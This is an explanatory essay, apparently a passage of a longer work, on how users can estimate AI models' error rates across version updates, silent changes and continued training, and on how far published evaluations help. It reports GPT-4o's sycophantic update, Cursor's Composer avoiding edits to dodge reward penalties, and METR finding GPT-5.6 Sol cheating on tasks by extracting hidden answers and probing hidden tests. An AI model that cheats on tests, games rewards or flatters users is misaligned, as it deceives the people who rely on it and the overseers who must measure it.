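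Suppose the old version got 90 of 100 contract summaries right, and the new one got 6 of its first 10 right. With a weight of 0.3, the old record counts as 27 right out of 30, and adding the new results gives an estimate of 33 out of 40, or 82.5%. With full weight, the estimate is 96 out of 110, or 87.3%.

If she starts afresh and treats every level of accuracy as equally likely, her estimate is (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 58.3%. The added 1 and 2 represent that starting assumption and keep her from drawing extreme conclusions from a few answers. Adding the same numbers to the calculation that uses a weight of 0.3 would lower its estimate slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

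The choice of weight can change what she does. With full weight, she would estimate an error rate of 12.7%, so she would stop checking summaries if checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 15%. With a weight of 0.3 or a fresh start, she would keep checking. Someone who doesn't notice the update uses full weight without choosing to.

The weight also determines how long old experience counts for more than new. The office worker who checks 25 answers a week across six kinds of task checks about four of each kind. If she gives full weight to 100 old answers of one kind, she needs about 24 weeks before the new version's record counts as much as the old one's. GPT-5.6 Sol will be available in ChatGPT for about that long. With a weight of 0.3, she needs about seven weeks.

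### What should set the weight?

The weight should depend on how much accuracy on a given kind of task usually changes from one version to the next. Call the typical size of this change, measured as a standard deviation, τ. An old record is an uncertain guide to the new version for two reasons. It comes from a limited sample, which adds a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the accuracy itself may have changed, which adds τ². Here p is the accuracy and n the number of old answers. Choosing the weight so that the discounted record has the same total uncertainty gives

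w = 1 / (1 + n × τ² / (p(1 − p)))

With 100 old answers and 90% accuracy, a weight of 0.3 is right if accuracy typically changes by about 4.6 percentage points between versions. The table shows how old experience loses value as versions differ more.

| Typical change between versions | What 100 old answers are worth | Most that any number of old answers can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 new answers | No limit |
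| 2 points | 69 | 225 |
| 5 points | 26 | 36 |
| 10 points | 8 | 9 |

The last column, p(1 − p)/τ², is the most that experience with an old version can be worth, measured in checked answers from the new one. If an update typically changes accuracy by 5 points, a user learns no more about the new version from ten thousand checked answers by the old one than she would from 36 by the new one. After the first hundred or so, more checks of the old version add almost nothing to what she will know after the update.

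The formula assumes that accuracy is as likely to fall as to rise. If new versions usually do better on her kind of task, she can add the expected gain to the old accuracy before discounting it. She should also reconsider the weight if the new results are surprising. If the new version were still right 90% of the time, the chance of six or fewer right answers out of ten would be only about 1.3%. A result that low suggests a larger change than usual and a weight below 0.3, although bad luck remains possible.

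Users rarely know τ. To estimate it, they would have to measure accuracy on the same kind of task across several versions, and each update gives them only one example of a change. With 100 checked answers per version and an accuracy of about 90%, luck alone typically makes the results for two versions differ by about 4 points, nearly as much as the change users want to measure. At OpenAI's recent average of 67 days between releases, five updates would take 11 months.

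The right weight can also differ between tasks and between updates. A provider might make a small correction one month and replace the whole model the next. It knows which change it made and can run both versions on thousands of test cases, so it can estimate the weight much better than its users can. Outsiders can get a rough idea from audits that compare benchmark scores across releases, if the benchmarks resemble their own work.

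A user who can't estimate well whether her old beliefs about a model still hold after an update can still weigh what happens if they are wrong. If she thinks the model misreads scanned invoices but the update has fixed this, she wastes a minute on each check, though the checks soon show her that the problem has gone. If she thinks it reads typed invoices reliably but the update has made it worse at this, she may lose far more, and she won't find out from checks because she has stopped making them. So after an update she has good reason to keep checking where the old version failed and to start checking again where it succeeded.

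## What if the model keeps changing while it is in use?

Providers replace old versions of AI systems with new ones, but they also change systems without renaming them, in some cases several times a day. People can still learn from experience with such a system, but the speed of change limits how precisely they can know its error rate, however many answers they check.

An AI system can change in four ways while keeping the same name. The provider can redirect an alias to a new version, alter the system layer around the model, add a memory that adapts to each user, or keep training the model while people use it.

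### An alias redirected to a new version

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the identifier "deepseek-chat" in May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten model releases under that identifier in nineteen months. DeepSeek kept the identifier so that customers' software would go on working. A developer who entered it in 2024 and never changed her software would have kept getting answers from new models. DeepSeek listed the releases publicly, so they weren't silent updates, but she would have had to read its notes to know about them.

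A model's name in a chat app can work the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name. The sycophantic update of April 2025 was one such change.

OpenAI began releasing that update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used GPT-4o every day that week could have talked to the old version, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and then the old one again.

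OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before its release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train the update, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

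This kind of change is especially hard to notice from experience. A user who judges answers by whether they sound right will count more of a more agreeable model's answers as correct, even if they have become less accurate. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and it did announce the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol.

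### Changes in the system layer

Users of Claude Code complained about its quality for six weeks in spring 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the models, while the models themselves stayed the same.

| Change | In effect | Result |
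|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers), to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse scores in internal tests |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop in one evaluation |

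Someone who used Claude Opus 4.6 on the default settings and often returned to idle sessions went through five different set-ups in 47 days. Developers who used the same model through the API saw none of these changes. Anthropic had explained the lower default reasoning effort in an in-product message, and users could change it back, but most didn't.

Faults in a provider's infrastructure can have similar effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The other two bugs disrupted how the model picked its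 next word, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The misrouting affected some people far more than others, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server next time. Suppose the wrong servers raised the error rate from 10% to 20%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average error rate would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but someone stuck on a wrong server would have seen twice as many errors. Two colleagues could therefore disagree about the same model and both be right about their own experience.

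### Memory that adapts to one user

Some assistants store facts about a user and use them in later conversations, so the user's answers can change even if the provider changes nothing. There is little evidence on how this affects reliability. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that user memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

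An assistant's memory could make it seem more accurate to a user when it hasn't improved. Suppose it remembers that she prefers one supplier and starts to favour that supplier when it compares offers. If she checks the comparisons against her own opinion, they will look right more often than before, because the assistant's errors now match hers.

Her record would also be less useful to colleagues who pool their checked answers, because memory makes each person's system slightly different. If the product allows it, she can ask the same question with memory off and compare the answers.

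### Continued training of a deployed model

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses data from live use to update some of its models within hours. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes the basic reward as 0.75 points for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects and 0 if the model shows no suggestion. Showing a suggestion therefore earns a positive reward on average only if she has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new checkpoint, or saved state of the model, and collect the data for the next one.

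In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. It collects users' reactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model and runs tests to check that nothing important has become worse. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

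These averages suggest that the updates help, but training on live use also taught Composer some unwanted habits. Cursor based part of the reward on the edits the model made, so Composer could avoid a penalty by making no edit. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, and the share of requests in which it edited code began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

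While this lasted, a programmer's mental model could have gone out of date within days. If she had learned that a clarifying question meant her request was ambiguous, she might have rewritten a clear request, not knowing that the question no longer meant that.

If Cursor releases a checkpoint every five hours, a user who checks five answers a day gets about one checked answer per checkpoint. If she treated each checkpoint as a new model, she would have no useful record. Successive checkpoints are probably very similar, so yesterday's answers are still good evidence about today's model, but she has to decide how far back to count answers.

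### The limit on learning under drift

Suppose that the model's error rate on one kind of task, p, moves steadily by d with each task the user checks. She estimates it by averaging her last n checked answers. Luck adds a squared error of p(1 − p)/n, as in the sample-size formula. Age adds another error, because her answers are on average about n/2 tasks old and the true rate has since moved by dn/2. The expected squared error is therefore about

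p(1 − p)/n + (dn/2)²

Looking further back reduces the effect of luck but increases the effect of age. To find the best compromise, she sets the derivative with respect to n to zero, which gives p(1 − p)/n² = d²n/2. Solving for n:

n = (2p(1 − p)/d²)^(1/3)

If the error rate is about 10% and changes by 0.01 percentage points per task, the best number of answers for her to average, n, is about 262. Chance then adds 0.00034 to the squared error and outdated answers add 0.00017, so her typical error, the square root of the sum, is about 2.3 percentage points. Averaging fewer answers would increase the error from chance, and averaging more would increase the error from outdated answers.

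| Drift per checked answer | Best number of answers to average | Typical remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 points | 1,216 | 1.1 points |
| 0.01 points | 262 | 2.3 points |
| 0.1 points | 56 | 4.9 points |
| 1 point | 12 | 10.5 points |

With the fastest drift in the table, the typical mistake in her estimate is as large as the error rate itself.

The office worker with six kinds of task checks about five contract summaries every six working days. If the error rate on contracts rises by 0.1 percentage points per working day, it rises by 0.12 points per checked summary. She gets the best estimate of the current error rate by averaging her results from the last 50 summaries, which cover 60 working days, and that estimate is typically off by about 5 points. Continuing at the same pace will never make it more accurate, because by the time she checks another summary, the oldest one in the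 average is too out of date to keep.

She can estimate the error rate more accurately by checking more often, because it then changes less between checks. But the error in her estimate falls only with the cube root of how often she checks, so she has to check eight times as often to halve it. If the model were fixed, checking four times as many answers would be enough. She could also halve the error by pooling results with seven colleagues who check at the same rate.

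If the drift were perfectly steady, she could draw a trend line through her results and estimate today's value from the end of the line. Hogarth and colleagues pointed out that this kind of regularity lets people learn in a changing environment. But the end of a trend line is less certain than a plain average, so she would need about four times as many answers for the same precision. Real updates also rarely follow a straight line.

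Changes in random directions do less harm than steady drift because they partly cancel out. Suppose a provider releases a checkpoint every five hours, and each one typically moves the error rate up or down by 0.2 points. After three weeks, or about 100 checkpoints, the error rate will typically have moved by 2 points, rather than the 20 it would have moved if every change had gone in the same direction. So frequent updates needn't make experience with the model worthless, provided each update is small and the provider corrects those that go wrong.

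### Why sudden jumps are worse

If the error rate drifts by 0.01 points per task, it moves 2.6 points over 262 tasks, and the user's average lags 1.3 points behind. If the same change comes all at once, her average is off by the full 2.6 points right after it. Gradual change also gives her some warning, because her most recent answers come from a model much like the current one. A sudden change doesn't, because all her earlier answers come from the old model.

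Real jumps can be much larger than 2.6 points. Suppose the error rate doubles from 10% to 20% overnight and she keeps averaging her last 262 answers. After 50 new answers, her estimate will be about 12% on average. If she thinks checking is worthwhile only above 15%, she will need about 131 new answers before the average passes that threshold. She may stop checking before then and never collect them.

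A jump does much less damage if she knows when it happened, because she can discard the old answers and start again. After 50 new answers, her estimate will typically be off by about 6 points in either direction due to chance, instead of about 8 points too low.

She would need a long time to find the date of a change from her own results. Distinguishing an error rate of 20% from one of 10% takes 102 checked answers. At five a day, that is about 20 working days, even if she combines all her tasks. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13% takes about 950 answers by NIST's formula, or 190 working days. A change may be reversed before then, as when Anthropic withdrew, after four days, its instruction to keep replies short.

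### What providers disclose

Users therefore depend on providers to tell them when something has changed. To examine how well providers do this, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their 29 questions covered version names, changelogs, chat apps, retirements, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring.

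One author did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. The evidence included more than 270 entries, each with a source, a date and a quotation. The other author checked whether the evidence justified the scores but didn't score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. Before giving all nine companies a zero on any question, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

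The average score was 16.4 out of a possible 37. Meta scored 8 and OpenAI 23. Two questions about chat apps didn't apply to Cohere, so its maximum was 35. It scored 22, a slightly higher share than OpenAI's.

| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Uses identifiers with a date or version | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
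| Allows outsiders to benchmark its models | 3 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Points out safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Includes chat app updates in the developers' changelog | 1 of 7 |
| States which snapshot its chat app uses | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that they are using the model it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

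Companies were much better at announcing new models and prices than at describing changes to existing models. Abraham and Bucknall say in one place that four companies document changes in behaviour and in another that three do, but either number is fewer than half. People who use chat apps get even less information than developers. An app may display "GPT-5", which is the name of a family of models, but no company disclosed which snapshot was answering.

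The safety results have a similar gap. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers use dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't state which snapshot produced the scores. Anthropic came closest to closing this gap when it stated that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But it took some of its figures for dangerous capabilities from the highest result among several internal versions, and outsiders still had no way to confirm which model they were using.

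The same model can also behave differently on another company's servers. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default. Hosts may also round a model's numbers to save memory, which can affect its answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall assessed, only Together AI disclosed how much it had rounded them. Another, Replicate, labels each model with a code computed from its contents, so customers can later confirm that they are using exactly the same model. This suggests that closed providers could also offer some proof that a model hasn't changed, though such a code wouldn't cover changes to other parts of a provider's system.

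These scores measure what companies disclose, not how often they change their models, so they can't show how common silent updates are today. A company may score low yet change its models very little, or score high and still make changes that nobody outside notices. Several earlier studies did find changes in behaviour, including Chen, Zaharia and Zou's study of ChatGPT, though the models it tested are now obsolete.

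### Can trust rest on the update process?

If no version stays fixed for long, a user might trust the way a provider makes and tests its updates rather than any particular version. She wouldn't need to know where today's model fails as long as she could count on the provider to catch any change that would hurt her.

Developers' own checks have missed several recent problems. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests. Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic then promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. Seven months later, the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the company's own use of the product. This bug was in a different part of the system, but users again noticed the problem before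 the company understood it.

These failures don't show how often the process fails, because companies seldom write at length about updates that went well. To estimate the rate, someone would have to count all the updates. By the rule of three, 300 updates in a row without harm would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are harmful. That would take 60 years at five major updates a year, but about two months at one checkpoint every five hours, so a company like Cursor could build up a record of its process much faster with frequent checkpoints. Someone would still have to test every checkpoint for harm, and a fault in the tests could affect all 300 results.

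If users stop checking for problems because they trust a company's tests, the company loses one of its better sources of information. Anthropic said that users made it possible to find and fix the Claude Code faults by reporting problems and posting examples that others could reproduce.

After the Claude Code incident, Anthropic promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model and to introduce risky changes gradually. Users can't easily confirm that a company keeps such promises. They would have better reason to trust the process if an outside body had agreed in advance which changes the company could make and how it had to test them.

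### Change control plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already has such an arrangement. A manufacturer may normally need new permission before making a significant change to an approved device, but a predetermined change control plan lets it request permission for a set of future changes in advance. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025.

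The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it approves both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. Other changes may still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

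In such a plan, the developer of the system that predicts hospital readmissions might state that it will retrain the system every year on recent patients and release a new version only if the error rate hasn't risen in any age group. The version that made 20 new errors on elderly patients would have failed this test, despite its better overall accuracy. The doctor could then have kept trusting the system on elderly patients without learning a new error boundary.

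The benefit depends on what the plan requires the developer to test. According to the text quoted by Innolitics, a consultancy, the methods should keep the device safe and effective across the populations it is meant for. If the developer tested only overall accuracy, the harmful version would pass. Even a test by age group would miss new errors that affected a group such as patients with one unusual condition.

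Forbidding updates wouldn't be a safe alternative. Hatherley describes how an unchanged model can become less accurate because its environment changes, for example if a hospital replaces its record-keeping software or begins to serve a different population. Hatherley also distinguishes occasional updates from continuous updating, in which a system keeps learning from new data, and notes that continuous updating may make it harder to distinguish treating patients from doing research on them. That could call for stricter oversight than a plan for a few known changes.

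Most makers of AI devices had no predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in 2023 to 2025, according to a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who called this a missed opportunity. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported the findings in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, although the underlying rules on approving devices are.

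It would be harder to write such a plan for a general-purpose chatbot. A device for reading heart scans has one intended use, so a regulator can ask for tests of that use in the relevant patients. People use ChatGPT for help with contracts, recipes and grief, and a change that makes it better at one of these may make it worse at another. A plan also can't cover unintended changes, such as the bugs at Anthropic, though it could require the provider to monitor the system for them.

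### When must a provider disclose a change?

Abraham and Bucknall propose a less demanding arrangement, in which providers would have to report changes but would not need permission for them. Existing rules, including the European Union's AI Act, often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them in terms of behaviour. The proposal replaces these words with three triggers for reporting.

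A capability trigger applies when a change moves benchmark results past a threshold, greatly alters what the model refuses to do or gives it a dangerous new ability. The provider must then fully re-evaluate the model. A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. The provider must then update its documentation. A component trigger applies when the provider changes part of the system layer, such as the system prompt, the routing or the computing power allowed per answer. The provider must then log the change within a fixed period.

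Component triggers would have covered much of what happened to Claude Code. The lower reasoning effort reduced the computing used for each answer, and the instruction to keep replies short was a change to the system prompt. A log would also have shown that Anthropic changed how it distributed requests on 29 August 2025. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic's engineers didn't immediately connect the two. Users with access to a log might have made the connection sooner, or they might have missed it among dozens of harmless entries. And if providers had two weeks to report a change, an instruction that lasted four days could be gone before its entry appeared.

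The triggers would have worked less well for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Flattery isn't a dangerous capability as the proposal defines it, and a drift trigger would have caught it only if the fixed prompts included situations where a model might flatter. Providers could also learn to keep their models' answers to those prompts stable while behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

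Continued training also lets small changes add up. Suppose a drift trigger applies when the error rate on some test moves by one point, and each checkpoint moves it by 0.05 points in the same direction. No single update comes near the threshold, but 20 of them reach it in just over four days. To catch this, the rule would have to compare each checkpoint with a fixed earlier one instead of the previous one.

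Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and somebody would have to decide which changes in behaviour matter. They expect providers to object to the cost, the extra scrutiny and the loss of flexibility, but point out that aviation and the drug industry operate under comparable rules. The proposal is also less suited to models that anyone can download and modify than to models run by the companies that made them.

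Outsiders would need permission to check what providers report. Six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be used to block it, usually because of clauses on competing products. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight.

Even a timely and accurate notice would give the office worker only part of the information she needs. She could use the date to identify which of her checked answers came from the old system and give them less weight. But she couldn't tell from an entry such as "updated system prompt" whether using the system for contracts or invoices had become riskier. Somebody would have to test the new system on tasks like hers to find that out.

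## Can published evaluations of each version replace experience?

Published evaluations can replace some of a user's experience with a new version, and she may be able to read them before using it. They can show how well the version does on average on a particular set of tasks, but they are much weaker guides to whether it will get her next contract or invoice right.

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 13 days before OpenAI released the model widely. Anyone who read the evaluation had some outside evidence about the model on their first day using it.

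### How much evidence an evaluation provides

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models 16,108 questions each. The office worker who checks five answers a day would need almost 13 years to check that many from one model. That many answers are enough to measure an error rate of about 10% to within half a percentage point.

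Testers can also include cases that a user meets only once a year, and they can ask the old and new versions the same questions to find new errors.

But a score is useful to the office worker only if the testers used tasks and settings like hers and judged correctness as she would. Even then, she has to work out from an average whether the answer in front of her is correct.

### Tasks unlike the user's own

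Suppose that a test contains 1,000 questions of three kinds, and a new version does better on two of them.

| Kind of question | Number | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 500 | 400 (80%) | 475 (95%) |
| Mathematics | 300 | 240 (80%) | 270 (90%) |
| Documents | 200 | 180 (90%) | 160 (80%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 (82%) | 905 (90.5%) |

The published average rises by 8.5 points, but the office worker's own average falls from 89% to 81.5% if 90% of her requests are about documents and 10% are about spreadsheet formulas, which are a kind of programming. She can calculate this only if the testers publish a separate result for each kind of question.

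*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across three generations of Google's Gemma models. Their average score on five tests rose from 51.8% in the first generation to 59.8% in the third, while their score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 44.8% to 29.7%.

A test's name can also be misleading. Zhou and colleagues rated the level of various abilities and kinds of knowledge that each question required. Questions from a civil service exam, supposedly a test of logical reasoning, also required considerable competence in most other areas. Three tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model would do on harder problems of the same kind.

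Even a test on the right subject may not be specific enough. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks based on the same dataset. For example, a model might use the same survey records to predict people's incomes well but their health badly. The paper therefore recommends testing a model on the exact prediction a user needs. It also found that a model's rating of its own skill at a task was a comparatively unreliable guide to how well it would do.

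### Different settings and tools

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions. A language model plays them through a "harness", software that shows it the state of the game and carries out its moves. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to features that OpenAI provides.

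The standard harness keeps only the model's own notes from one request to the next. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested the model with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
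| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affected scores with the adapted harness, but with the standard one it changed them by up to 45 points, and low effort did worse than none. A user who had seen the results for only one harness couldn't have predicted those for the other.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI noticed that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

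OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so the adapted harness is probably closer to what people get in those products. The standard result is more relevant to a company whose own software discards the model's reasoning. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and plans to publish both results from now on.

A user also needs to know which model the testers used. Abraham and Bucknall found that companies seldom let outsiders confirm that the tested model is the same one they are getting.

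### What counts as success

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on whether a model finishes the games and how many actions it needs compared with people, so Astra's 62.7% doesn't mean that it failed 37.3% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a scoring rule. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can keep running. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

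METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to score its work. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
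|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and the choice between them changes how the model ranks. According to Transformer, the 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour estimate would mean it could finish half of the tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

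For most users, the figure that counts cheating as failure is the most relevant, because a program that passes its tests by a trick may not work. That figure could still understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids this problem but left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so users may see more or less cheating than the testers did.

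Even a precise time horizon wouldn't be enough for a user to decide which answers to check, because it is the task length at which the model fails half the time. Someone who checks an answer whenever the error rate is above 10% needs to know which tasks the model gets right at least nine times out of ten, and those are probably much shorter.

### Predicting success on a single task

An average score doesn't show which questions a model will get right, so Zhou and colleagues developed a method for predicting success on each one. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and volume of work. The model under test then answers the questions. Its ability on each scale is the difficulty at which it gets about half the questions right.

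The simplest way to predict success is to compare the two sets of numbers. If a is the model's ability on one scale and d is the question's demand, the chance of success on that scale is

1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

For an ability of 4, this gives 73% when the demand is 3 and 27% when it is 5. The formula then combines the results for all the scales with the question's guessability. It gives low values extra influence because one serious weakness can be enough to make the model fail.

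Zhou and colleagues got better predictions by training a program called a random forest on each model's results. They measured its accuracy with the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Questions to predict | AUC, averaged over 15 models |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 |
| Any questions, using only the model's average score | 0.50 |

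Suppose the office worker gets 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and has time to check 300. If she picks them at random, she will find about 30 errors. If she checks the 300 that a predictor rates as riskiest, she will find about 63 errors at an AUC of 0.75 and 77 at 0.84, assuming that the risk ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUC of 0.75, about 5% of the answers she doesn't check will be wrong.

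Her results might be worse than this. On new benchmarks, accuracy fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of the predictor's success also came from features unrelated to ability, such as whether a question was multiple choice. Three such features alone gave an AUC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. The office worker doesn't ask multiple-choice questions, so that feature wouldn't help her.

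*Beyond Scores* (2026) used a related method to predict how 41 language models would do on individual mathematics questions. Its predictions were better than chance, both within a benchmark and from one benchmark to another.

### Predictions for models that nobody has tested much

Zhou and colleagues fitted their main predictor separately to each model's answers, so someone has to test each new version and fit the predictor again. They found that a smaller selection of questions gave nearly the same ability profiles, which reduces the testing needed.

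Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tried to estimate a new model's abilities from very few answers. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used the answers of 55 models to estimate how hard each question was and which abilities it required. They then treated the other ten models as new and asked each a few questions, choosing each question based on the model's earlier answers to learn as much as possible.

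After 16 questions, they could predict the new models' scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points, and after 128 questions, below 6 points. For a task the model gets right 90% of the time, such a forecast would be worth roughly 12 checked answers to the office worker. She needs 15 working days to collect 12 answers for each of her six kinds of task, so forecasts for all six would save her about three weeks.

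She could then combine the forecast with her own results, as she would a discounted record of an old version. Suppose the forecast accuracy on contracts is 90%, and the model gets 14 of her first 20 contracts right. If she counts the forecast as 12 answers, her combined estimate is (10.8 + 14) / (12 + 20), or 77.5%.

These forecasts are for a model's average performance on a task, so they don't identify which contract it will get wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also chose the ten "new" models at random, not by date, which makes the problem easier than predicting the performance of a model better than all its predecessors. Their main analysis left out reasoning models, although a preliminary test suggested that the method works for them too.

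Predicting whether an agent will succeed is harder, because success depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts which coding tasks an agent will complete. Its test on a new benchmark excludes agents whose language model or surrounding software was not in the predictor's training data, so it doesn't show how well the predictor would work for a user who has just received a new version.

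### How quickly scores expire

Fan and colleagues say that organisations often rely on one version's score after its successor has arrived, for example when deciding which model to buy. To find out whether this is safe, the researchers tested three successive generations of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, four lines of models that anyone can download. They gave each of the 12 models five tests of truthfulness, social bias and safety, each with 200 questions asked in three formats.

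From one generation to the next, a model's score on a test rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Fan and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce an average change of about 2.2 points. Of the 40 changes, 19 (47.5%) were declines. The largest decline was in Qwen's TruthfulQA score, which fell from 51.3% to 24.7%.

Six of the 19 drops in score were smaller than 2.2 points and could easily be due to chance. Newer generations scored 2.3 points higher on average. But the changes varied so much that someone who knew only the old score could hardly have guessed whether the new one would be higher or lower.

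These results suggest that τ, the typical change in accuracy between versions, is roughly 10 percentage points after allowing for chance. With a change of that size and accuracy near 60%, as in these tests, even unlimited experience with one generation would be worth no more than about 24 checked answers from the next.

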